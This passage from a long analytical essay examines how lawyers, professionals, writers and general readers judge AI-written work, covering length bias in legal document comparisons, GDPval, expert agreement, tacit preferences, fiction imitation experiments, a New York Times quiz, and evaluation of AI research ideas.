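| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

If the lawyers had cared only about length, the excellent document's win rate would have fallen from 70.3% to 29.7%. If they had ignored length, it would have stayed at 70.3%. The actual figure of 43.7% lies between the two. To estimate how much of the original preference to attribute to length, Yang and colleagues split it into a part L, for length, and a part Q, for everything else:

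win rate when longer = 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

win rate when shorter = 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points. Q is their average minus 50%, or 7.0 points. L is about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. By this calculation, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent document 57.0% of the time if the two documents had been equally long.

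The estimate is imprecise because only twelve lawyers took part. The researchers' 95% range for the share due to length runs from about 44% to 94%.

The calculation also assumes that the excellent document gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter, and that nothing else about the pair changes. The data only show that the gain and loss total 26.7 points. If the gain was twice the loss, length accounts for 17.8 of the original 20.3 points, or about 87%. If the loss was twice the gain, length accounts for 8.9 points, or about 44%. There is some reason to doubt that the gain and loss are equal, because length mattered much more among short answers than among long ones on the French chatbot arena, and the rebuilt pairs contain more text than the originals.

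### Length as bias and length as thoroughness

The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer documents. A legal memo can be longer because it covers an exception that a shorter one misses, and the instructions for excellent documents asked for completeness and depth. The new, longer version of an intermediate document may also have covered more than the old one. If so, it was better, and the calculation wrongly attributes the improvement to length alone. The rewriting could also have made the document worse by padding it, in which case the calculation understates the effect of length.

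But if longer documents won because the extra words were useful, a larger difference in length should have produced a larger preference. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher level 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length, and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers seem more likely to have favoured the longer document out of habit than because they valued what the extra words contained.

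The lawyers also worked quickly. At 250 words a minute, a common reading speed, a person can read 480 words in 1.92 minutes. In about half of the pairs, the two documents differed in length by more than 480 words. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers had already seen some of the text, but many must have skimmed. Length is an attractive shortcut for someone who is skimming, because it is visible at a glance.

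The lawyers chose the higher level in 70.8% of the comparisons that took longer than the median and in 64.9% of the faster ones. Slower, more careful readers may have noticed real improvements that others missed.

The lawyers probably used length as a shortcut, but the experiment can't show how often it misled them. A better test would be to lengthen the weaker document by repeating its points in different words, or shorten the excellent one without removing any of its points. Lawyers who then chose the longer document would be rewarding length itself.

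This uncertainty also affects the case for comparing pairs. The estimated win rate of 57.0% for documents of equal length is close to the checklists' 54.2%, so much of the apparent advantage of comparing pairs may come from sensitivity to length. However, the two figures come from different groups of lawyers and pairs, and nobody repeated the checklist scoring with the lengths reversed.

### Whether "excellent" documents were better

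The researchers defined each document's quality as the level they told the model to produce. Asking for excellent analysis does not guarantee it, and nobody established independently that each "excellent" document was better than its rivals. A lawyer who chose the intermediate document may have made a mistake or preferred a shorter document that answered the client's question. The 66.9% is therefore not an accuracy rate, unlike a score on questions with known answers.

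As a precaution, the researchers considered several ways to produce differences in quality, such as using models of different sizes. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience found the differences produced by the instructions realistic. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, preferred excellent documents to good ones in 69 of 100 comparisons, and good documents to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Other methods produced agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers wanted a less obvious difference. GPT-5.4's agreement is weak support because the model may also favour length.

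Lawyers with four to seven years of experience chose the higher level 74.3% of the time, while those with at least 20 years chose it only 55.7% of the time. This is another reason to doubt that the excellent documents were clearly better legal work, since the most senior lawyers should have noticed. That group had only seven lawyers, so a few people's tastes could explain the result. It would also fit a preference for brevity among people who have spent decades reading other lawyers' drafts.

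All six qualities also rose and fell together, so the lawyers never had to weigh a strength in one against a weakness in another. Real legal work often has both, as when a memo is thorough but unclear.

### Professionals who took an hour per comparison

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked professionals to make blind comparisons of work by AI models and people, which took more than an hour each on average. The full collection has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and real estate, and the researchers used 220 of these for the published comparisons. People with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. A task typically took a professional several hours and might call for a spreadsheet, a slide presentation or an engineering drawing.

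Graders from the same occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the file names but did not edit the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

The human graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as or better than the professional's, the highest figure among seven models. OpenAI also built an automated grader, but this score doesn't use it. The score is from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced all seven.

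Claude did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of documents and slides. OpenAI's GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost to the professionals mainly because of its formatting. Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini most often lost because they had not followed the instructions fully. Although GPT-5 was the most accurate model, the graders did not like its work best.

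Some of what looks like style here is quality, so the graders weren't necessarily being superficial. A client can't use a slide on which the text runs off the edge. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers then told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate against the professionals rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers also told it to check its work for correctness and avoid unnecessary words, so better formatting may not account for the whole improvement.

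A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing work was. The researchers took tasks in which GPT-5 had lost and asked other professionals how serious its failures were. They most often said the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. In about 29% of the ratings, they called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and judged GPT-5's work better than the human's.

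### How often experts agree

Two GDPval graders who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, by a measure that gives partial credit. A preference for the AI's work counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0. Then

agreement = 1 − the difference between the two graders' scores

If one grader prefers the AI and another calls a tie, they count as half agreeing. By this measure, two people who chose at random and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time, and two who chose at random and used all three answers equally often would agree about 56%. The professionals agreed more than that but still disagreed often, even after an hour with the work. They agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

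In *JudgmentBench*, two lawyers who judged the same levels in the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the documents. This is almost exactly the rate expected if each lawyer independently chose the higher level two thirds of the time. Beyond this general preference for the higher level, the lawyers showed little sign of agreeing on which tasks had the better excellent documents.

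Experts judging long research reports also disagreed often. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied reports that AI systems had compiled from the scientific literature to answer computer science questions. Five experts, four of them with doctorates, read and ranked three reports per question, with ties allowed, which took them 45 to 50 minutes per question. The researchers split the rankings into pairs of reports, each judged by two experts. The two experts agreed on which report was better, or that the reports tied, in 55.0% of pairs.

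This figure is lower than GDPval's partly because it gives no credit when one expert sees a tie and the other a winner. Hwang and colleagues write that half credit for such cases would raise it to 82.9%, but even if all the remaining 45.0% of pairs received half credit, agreement would reach only 77.5%. The 82.9% must come from a different calculation, such as giving those cases full credit. By GDPval's measure, agreement on the research reports could be anywhere from 55.0% to 77.5%, so the two studies don't show which group of experts agreed more.

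Agreement among experts also depends on how much the systems they compare differ in quality. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at one strong, one middling and one weak system, agreement was substantially higher than among all six, several of which were close in quality. Low agreement can therefore mean that the systems are similar rather than that the experts are careless.

Some of the disagreement came from the experts' different ideas of a good report. They also rated individual qualities, such as relevance and whether a report's sources supported its claims. One expert's overall preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether claims had proper support. Averaging ratings from more experts would give a steadier result, but it would be a compromise between different standards.

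Overall preferences are also a poor way to measure a particular quality. An AI judge scored how fully each report covered the subject. Its scores matched the overall preferences of experts who knew the general area of the question in only 25.0% of pairs, but matched the same experts' direct ratings of coverage in 58.3%. A developer who wants to know how fully a system covers a subject should therefore ask about coverage directly, as with a checklist, instead of inferring it from which report people prefer.

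Presentation was difficult to remove even here. The researchers put all the reports into the same format so that experts wouldn't favour a familiar layout. The experts ranked reports from one system, Elicit, lower than the AI judge did, and the researchers suspect that the reformatting may have spoiled reports designed for a different layout.

### Preferences that people can't put into words

Checklists can only include what someone has managed to write down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's preferences this leaves out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with decisions people made about them, such as accepting a scientific paper, granting a patent or voting for a joke. These were real decisions rather than blind ratings, and some of the people making them probably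 knew who wrote the text.

The researchers trained three kinds of model to predict which texts people had preferred:

- The first used only checks that a computer program can carry out, such as whether code passes its tests. They call this part of preference verifiable.
- The second also used criteria written in words, such as whether every step of a proof follows from the last, which a language model applied to each text. What these criteria add is the articulable part.
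- The third learned from the texts and decisions themselves, and could also use the scores from the checks and criteria. Whatever it predicts beyond the second model is a candidate for the tacit part, meaning standards that people share but struggle to state.

They measured each model by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that words can capture is

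share = (score of second model − 0.5) / (score of third model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories on Reddit, the second model scored 0.665 and the third 0.792. Measured from 0.5, the second model's gain was about 57% of the third's (0.165 / 0.292), so the written criteria did not account for the other 43%.

The gap might exist only because the researchers hadn't thought of enough criteria, so they kept searching for new ones. They used how often each search found something new to estimate the value of the criteria still missing. Increasing the criteria for the Reddit stories from 8 to 144 raised the second model's score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that it would level off at 0.668.

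Written criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Some individual tasks were exceptions, with the criteria missing up to 28% in programming and 26% in mathematics. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers had expected. The criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on Reddit jokes, although programs could check relatively little of it.

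The share also depended on who was judging. For scientific papers, written criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. For fiction, they captured everything the third model could predict about expert lists of the best stories, but only 57% of what it could predict about Reddit votes. Experts who select a few winners may follow standards that are easier to state, or may be more used to stating them.

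People also don't always choose the answer that can be shown to be correct. On a mathematics website, programs that checked for correctness did little better than guessing at predicting which answer the asker would accept. Written criteria, such as whether the argument was brief and clear, did somewhat better. The programs may have been poor at checking informal proofs, but readers can also pass over a correct answer for one they understand.

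Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have proven that the unexplained part is tacit knowledge. The written criteria came from online sources and language models, and a language model applied them, so an expert's checklist or a better judge might capture more. When two people examined texts that the third model rated much higher than the second did, they often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea. Clear writing can be style or quality, so the unexplained part can't be assigned wholly to either.

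The researchers also had to decide which features to exclude as irrelevant, and they sometimes compared texts only with others of similar length. Like style control, these choices may remove some differences in quality along with the bias.

Two differences may explain why the articulable share for law was high even though Harvey's checklists did poorly. The legal texts in this collection were mostly patent applications, comments on proposed regulations and answers on a public website, not work for a law firm's clients. The researchers also chose criteria for how well they predicted people's decisions, whereas Harvey's lawyers wrote theirs in advance to describe what a good document should contain. A checklist built from lawyers' past choices would probably predict their next choices better, but if those lawyers favoured long documents, it would reward length too.

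## Fiction and poetry judged by writers and general readers

A story can't be separated from its style. A rater who rewards the layout of a legal memo may be overlooking the advice in it, but a reader who enjoys the rhythm of a novelist's sentences is enjoying part of what the novel is for. The complaint that readers judge style rather than quality therefore has to mean something narrower in fiction and poetry. It may mean that readers like a passage at first glance for features they would tire of over a whole book, or that the style reveals the author and readers respond to the author's identity.

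### Imitating fifty authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers and AI models imitated 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Kazuo Ishiguro and Virginia Woolf. Nearly all of the 28 writers were students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They chose whom to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 samples of the author's writing, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The researchers took that account from a real passage by the author.

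Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human passages. In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the same instructions. All three models are now several generations old.

For the second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to produce the passage from the description. They left out the passage that the human writers had imitated. The fine-tuned copies still had much more to learn from than the writers' 20 samples. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, puts the difference at a factor of 583.

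Readers then compared one human and one AI passage with the same content, without knowing who had written either. The trained readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 British and American online participants with college degrees. To judge quality, readers picked the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the real author's passage and picked the imitation closer to it. The researchers did not ask readers to choose between the AI and the real authors, because readers might have recognised the originals or found them online. The results therefore don't show that readers prefer AI writing to the real authors' work.

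### Before and after training on the authors' books

| AI model | Judged on | Readers | Odds ratio | AI win rate | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | Quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted | Style | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted | Style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
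| Fine-tuned | Quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned | Style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

These odds ratios are easy to misread. The researchers divided the odds that readers chose an AI passage by the odds that they chose a human one. Every pair contained one of each, so the result is the AI's ordinary odds squared:

odds ratio = (win rate / (1 − win rate))²

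A win rate of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33, and 2.33 squared is about 5.4. The win rates for the fine-tuned models are the researchers' own estimates, and those for the prompted models follow from the formula. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that trained readers preferred human text to the prompted models' text by a factor of six to eight, but by this calculation they chose the human text only about two and a half to three times as often.

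With prompting alone, trained readers clearly preferred the human passages, while general readers thought the AI passages were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. The results for prompting combine three models, but only GPT-4o was fine-tuned. For ChatGPT alone, fine-tuning raised the win rate on quality far more among trained readers (from 19.3% to 57.8%) than among general readers (from 62.1% to 69.9%), according to figures in Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro*.

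The trained readers' preference for the quality of the fine-tuned passages is also the least certain of the four results. The margin of error for the AI's win rate runs from about 52% to 63%, and it mainly accounts for differences between readers. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, one per author. The AI led on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but general readers made 63 of the 72 comparisons for each author, so this consistency mostly reflects their judgments.

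Trained readers also agreed with each other more than general readers did. The kappas and win rates imply that two trained readers comparing the quality of a fine-tuned model's passage and a human's would choose the same one about 84% of the time, compared with about 63% for two general readers. Trained readers found the AI's passage clearly better in some pairs and clearly worse in others. General readers moderately preferred the AI's writing but hardly agreed on which of its passages were strongest.

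### The reasons each group gave

Both groups had to explain their choices in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. Trained readers wrote more, an average of 126 words compared with 79, and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the passage's tone was justified.

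In one pair, a passage about a character called Kant was full of internet slang. A trained reader liked it because the slang suited the character and brought out his humour. A general reader had to reread the passage and preferred the plainer version. Both readers understood the text but wanted different things from it.

Other disagreements look more like mistakes. One general reader, comparing imitations of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so their length would be a reason to choose the passage in a test of style, although it is a fair complaint about quality that would also apply to Wallace's own writing.

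Trained readers often noticed the same fault independently. Two of them said an imitation of Annie Ernaux explained too much, and both preferred how the narrator of the rival passage admitted to not knowing what yogurt was. Their agreement was therefore partly about particular sentences, which anyone can examine.

The companion paper's claim that general readers consistently preferred AI writing is weaker than it sounds. It rests on a panel of 131 readers, with five judging each pair of passages. The majority chose the prompted models' passages for quality in 56% of 150 pairs, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The panel of 516 is better evidence of what general readers prefer.

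### Better writing or fewer giveaways

Fine-tuning may have won over the trained readers by improving the writing or by removing the signs that an AI had written it. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that passages with higher detection scores did worse with trained readers in the first round, while general readers' judgments were much less closely related to the scores.

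That finding adds little, because Pangram flagged nearly every prompted passage as AI and never flagged a human one. Its score was therefore almost equivalent to a label of who wrote the passage. In the style test, a high score lowered a passage's odds of being preferred by a factor of 6.3, which is almost the same as the trained readers' preference for human text (1 / 0.16 is about 6.3). The finding can't show whether those readers disliked the passages because they recognised an AI or because the writing was worse.

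Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés explained 16.4% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, it explained 1.3%, an estimate that could be zero. The three features of style that the researchers measured together explained 25.4% before fine-tuning, leaving about three quarters of the penalty unexplained.

Clichés can give away AI text, but they are also faults in the writing, so a reader who marks a passage down for a worn-out metaphor is judging it correctly, whoever wrote it. The judgement goes wrong only if the reader takes the cliché as a sign of AI and then marks down the rest of the passage too. This may well have happened in the first round, since several of the writers considered themselves good at spotting AI text. The researchers could test this by adding the same clichés to human passages, or by giving trained readers false labels.

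Fine-tuning more likely improved the AI's style than merely hid the signs of AI. Trained readers had the author's own passage for comparison, and the AI's win rate with them rose from 29% to 74% after fine-tuning. Hiding the signs of AI would not by itself bring a passage closer to Atwood's style than a trained writer's imitation. General readers also liked ChatGPT's prose better after fine-tuning, although signs of AI had not put them off before.

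The case is less clear for quality, because a 58% win rate could reflect both some improvement and the removal of a penalty. Closely matching an author's style also doesn't guarantee good writing. According to Revista Bula, readers chose the AI's imitations of Ishiguro 94% of the time for style but only 49% of the time for quality.

### What a short passage leaves out

Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the 450-word limit by arguing that a passage this long isolates the voice and style a writer must sustain through a book. They accept that the models they tested could not manage plot and theme over thousands of words by themselves, but expect later models to do so. The companion paper concedes that short passages may not reflect plot, character development or structure.

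The study also did not test invention, because the instructions told both the writers and the models what happens in the passage. The study compared how well they could put the original author's scene into words.

This was not unfair to the human writers, since their passages also had no earlier or later chapters to draw on, but it does limit what the results show about whole books. A striking phrase may please a reader once and become tiresome by the tenth page. The fine-tuned models could write the good sentences that a good literary novel needs, but a novel can fail in many ways that a reader can't see from a single page.

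### ChatGPT's poems and famous poets

General readers had already shown a preference for accessible AI writing in poetry. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry...*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed poems by ChatGPT and well-known human poets to people without expertise in poetry. eWeek reports that the researchers used five poems by each of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot.

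In the first experiment, participants said whether a human or an AI had written each poem. They were right 46.6% of the time, which is too far below 50% to be luck over 16,340 judgements. So they could perceive some difference between the two kinds of poem, but they tended to mistake the AI poems for human ones.

In the second, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. According to Nature Asia, one group was told that the poems were by humans, another that they were by AI, and a third was told nothing about the author. The third group, which was blind, rated the AI's poems higher than the human ones. The AI label lowered ratings regardless of who had written the poem, as it has in other experiments.

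Porter and Machery suggest that these readers found simple poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for the incoherence of a machine. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The two positions are compatible, because people can enjoy a banal poem. The blog Marginal Revolution (2024) took this view, remarking that people's poor taste does little to reduce the importance of the result. In the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, a professor of poetry also thought that the explanation might simply be taste.

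### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson of the New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of short passages. Readers chose the one that read better to them. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the AI was Claude Opus 4.5 and the votes split as follows:

| Genre | Human passage from | Chose human | Chose AI |
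|---|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Fantasy | Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Science writing | Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Historical fiction | Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Poetry | Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as independent support for their findings, reporting that more than 86,000 readers took it and 54% preferred AI. The five results in the table average only 51% for the AI. The 54% may be the share of readers who chose the AI's passage at least three times out of five, or it may come from a different date.

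On either figure, the AI's lead depends on the Sagan pair. In the other four pairs, the human passages won an average of 52% of the votes. With 86,000 readers, the result for these five pairs is very precise, but one pair per genre is weak evidence about the genre. Readers may, for example, have found that passage of Sagan's dull.

The way the newspaper made the pairs also complicates the comparison. mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, quotes its explanation that the AI chose a strong piece of existing writing and then had to "craft its own version using its own voice". Claude therefore always had a finished human passage to work from, which the human authors did not. mleddy thought some of the passages Claude chose were not especially good. One pair was probably not blind for readers of modern American poetry, because the human passage was so well known that mleddy expected any of them to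 recognise it at once.

Claude's versions also changed the subjects of the originals. Bishop's battered fish became a dead owl, and McCarthy's speech about war became a conversation about a church without a roof. A reader might therefore choose a version for its subject rather than its writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both passages the same content.

FlowingData (2026) objects that isolated passages don't need sustained coherence, and expects that longer ones would favour human writers for now. This objection is stronger against the quiz than against the imitation experiment. Claude wrote its paragraphs to stand alone, but McCarthy and Mantel wrote theirs for particular places in long novels, and quiz readers saw them without the characters and events that give them much of their force.

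### A close reading of the five pairs

The LessWrong post goes through the quiz pair by pair. Its author, who claims no training in literary analysis, had preferred the human passage every time and wanted to explain why. In the passage from *Blood Meridian*, a character says that asking men what they think of war is like asking them what they think of stone. The post points out that the comparison works in several ways, since stone was there before people, lasts, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Claude's version has no comparison of this kind.

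In the passage from *Wolf Hall*, each sentence gives a reason for the one before it. A man should hide his past because uncertainty gives him power, since people fill in what they don't know with their own fears. The post argues that Claude's version, about a man who writes letters with several meanings, makes seven assertions that do not support one another.

A commenter disagreed and found an argument in the same seven sentences, which was that texts can carry several meanings and clever people use this to survive. The commenter especially admired the idea of a meaning hidden even from the writer, and thought the passage demonstrated its point by having several meanings itself. This reading is generous, but it is based on the words of the passage as much as the post's reading is.

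Others can check each claim in such a dispute against the text, so it can make progress that a vote can't. But the post's author wrote the analysis after learning which passages were Claude's. In the Queneau experiment, AI models praised or condemned the same phonetic spelling depending on the label, and human critics may also find the faults they expect. A better test would have critics write their analyses before they learn who wrote each passage.

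Another commenter, who had also chosen the human passage five times out of five, noticed that Claude used much the same voice in every genre, while the human authors all differed. Because readers judged each pair separately, this repetition could not count against Claude in the quiz. Readers can prefer a voice in most comparisons and still find it monotonous if they read it in every book.

### Whether readers were guessing the author

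In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read argues that tests of preference may be tests of identification. People want to prefer human writing, and they consistently say they do when the passages are labeled. In a blind test, he suggests, they first decide from the style which passage is human and then prefer it. If they wrongly associate smooth prose with people and difficult prose with machines, they choose the AI passage by mistake. Read expects tastes to change as these associations do, so clumsy sentences might one day be popular as a sign of a human author.

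The poetry experiment fits this account, since readers preferred the AI's poems and tended to think that people had written them. But Porter and Machery explain the link the other way round, saying that readers took the AI's poems for human work because they liked them. The data can't show whether the preference or the belief came first.

The label effect in the Queneau experiment suggests that wrong guesses about authorship have little effect on readers' preferences. If those readers had guessed wrong 53.4% of the time, as the poetry readers did, GPT-4's win rate would have been less than half a percentage point higher than if they had guessed wrong half the time. Even if every reader had mistaken the AI's passage for the human one, the gain would have been only about seven points.

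Labels may affect judgements of beauty more than judgements of how well a passage fits a named style, which that experiment tested. Still, Read's explanation is unlikely to account for most of a 70% win rate. It may account for much more of a close result like the newspaper's.

Read also argues that developers train chatbots on exactly this kind of choice between two answers, so a chatbot that wins a quiz is doing what they optimised it to do. This is a good reason not to treat a win as proof of literary merit in general. But it doesn't explain the fine-tuned models' success, because their last stage of training used novels rather than votes and made their writing more popular with both groups.

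### How the writers reacted

A few weeks after the imitation experiment, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten, another trained reader or a general reader had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's.

Many of the writers were shaken. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognising AI writing. Another went back to their own work to look for something a machine could not mimic. A third had not believed that AI could be funny or understand irony, but pointed out that these were short excerpts, not a novel. The choice of pairs must have made the reactions stronger, since the human writing had lost in all 15 pairs that each writer saw.

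One writer admitted to reading mainly for "just readability" and worried about having chosen easier passages over more original ones. Trained readers are supposed to have overcome this habit. If the format of the test encouraged it, their verdict on the fine-tuned passages may reflect their training less than their qualifications suggest.

Other writers placed the value of literature outside the finished text. One argued that writing is a way of seeing and thinking, and that AI takes away what the process gives the writer. Another argued that readers buy a book expecting another mind behind it. These are serious reasons to care who wrote something, but the blind comparison excluded them on purpose. They could have been raised just as well before the results came in, and they don't show that the earlier choices were wrong.

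### Readers' preference and trained judgement

The case for treating readers' preference as the standard is that fiction is meant to affect its readers. A comic novel that makes its readers laugh has succeeded, and no other fact could show that it wasn't funny to them. This differs from a medical answer, which can be wrong even if every patient likes it, because its correctness depends on facts about the patient's health. On this view, clear, flowing prose is part of a story's quality for general readers who like it, rather than a distraction from that quality.

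Trained readers may also prefer what they were taught to prefer. The 28 judges had written the human passages themselves, and most came from similar programmes, so the passages they preferred in the first round followed standards they had all learned. One told Chakrabarty that American writing programmes homogenise writing much as AI does, and another said that students arrive having read the same books. This shared education could partly explain the judges' high agreement.

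For some purposes, general readers are the right judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked whether AI writing could harm the market for authors' books, a harm that American courts consider when they decide whether copying is fair use. Sales depend on what buyers like, whether or not they have good taste. Even then, a blind test is only part of the evidence, because book buyers usually see the author's name on the cover and many choose a book for it.

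The case for trained judgement is that people can be mistaken about a text by their own standards. A reader who rejects a difficult but coherent poem as incoherent has a false belief about it, and might like it better after a second reading or a good explanation. Trained readers have more practice noticing how a passage works, and they can often point to the line that supports their view.

The writers' choices in the imitation experiment also changed when the writing changed. Although they had a professional interest in believing that people write better than machines, they chose the AI's passages more often than not once the clichés were gone. General readers preferred the AI's passages both before and after the clichés were removed, so their preference is less informative about what had improved.

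These arguments conflict less than they appear to if the standard is what general readers would prefer after reading attentively and at length, rather than after a single paragraph. Trained readers are useful because they may predict that preference, though they can be wrong. By this standard, the fine-tuned models' passages have a good claim to be at least as well written as the human imitations, since both groups preferred them. General readers' 57% preference for the prompted models' passages is much weaker evidence, because those readers barely agreed with one another and the trained readers found faults that might have bothered anyone who read on.

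None of these experiments had readers reread a passage or finish a book. Researchers could give people whole novels without authors' names and record who reached the end, who wanted another by the same author, and who still thought well of the book a month later.

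## Research ideas judged before and after they were carried out

A rater who sees only a research proposal has to guess whether it will lead to good research. In two linked studies, researchers at Stanford University compared such guesses with how the research turned out. Blind expert raters at first scored an AI model's ideas higher than researchers' ideas. After other researchers had spent about 100 hours carrying out each of 43 ideas, the AI's ideas no longer scored higher. The comparison of cola sip tests with later sales was similar, but it did not use random assignment.

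### Where the ideas came from

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one project proposal each. Every project had to be a new way of prompting a language model, which means wording or arranging its instructions. Such projects are cheap to carry out. The researchers had ten days and chose from seven topics, such as reducing social bias or writing better computer code. They received $300 each, and those with the five best-rated ideas received another $1,000.

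The 49 writers spent an average of 5.5 hours on their proposals, and 37 of them thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their proposed idea at about the top 43% compared with their past ideas. The study therefore compared the AI's ideas with experts' ordinary ideas, not their best.

The AI was a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas and threw out near-duplicates, which left about 200. It expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament in which Claude repeatedly picked the better of two. For each human proposal, the researchers took a top-ranked AI proposal on the same topic. Si also picked 49 of the AI's proposals by hand to form a third group.

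### Making the wording uniform

All the writers, human and AI, filled in the same template, with sections for a problem, a motivation, a method, an experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style. It was told it could change wording, punctuation and layout and replace informal phrases, but had to keep all examples, datasets and method names. Si checked each rewritten human proposal for lost content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the AI's proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

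Chatbot arenas adjust for style statistically after people vote, whereas rewriting removes differences in style before anyone rates the text. Rewriting can also deal with features that nobody thought to measure, such as a chatty tone or awkward grammar. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) describes a lighter version of this control. The researchers removed the templates, fonts and layouts from 15 papers by people before ten experts compared them with five AI papers. This hides where a paper appeared, but an expert may still recognise its prose.

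Rewriting can't remove differences in what the writers chose to include. The AI's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and the rewriting model was not allowed to add or cut content. It also kept the names of the methods. In one published pair on translation, a human proposal called "Translation with LLMs through Prompting with Long-Form Context" received an average overall score of 4, and the AI's "Linguistic Pivot Constellation" received 6.7. A grand name doesn't always help. In another pair, the proposal called "Semantic Divergence Minimization" scored 3.3, and the one with the plainer name "LLM Directed Retrieval Querying" scored 4.7. But a grand name can make a familiar method sound new, and measuring how much would require an experiment that gave the same proposal two different names.

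The 50% result in the trial makes a label effect unlikely, but reviewers could still have preferred something the AI's proposals had more of, such as detail or ambition.

### The first scores

Seventy-nine researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, reviewed the proposals. Twenty-four of them had also written one, but nobody reviewed their own. Each proposal received two to four reviews, and each review took 32 minutes on average. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10, with each idea counted once.

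| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

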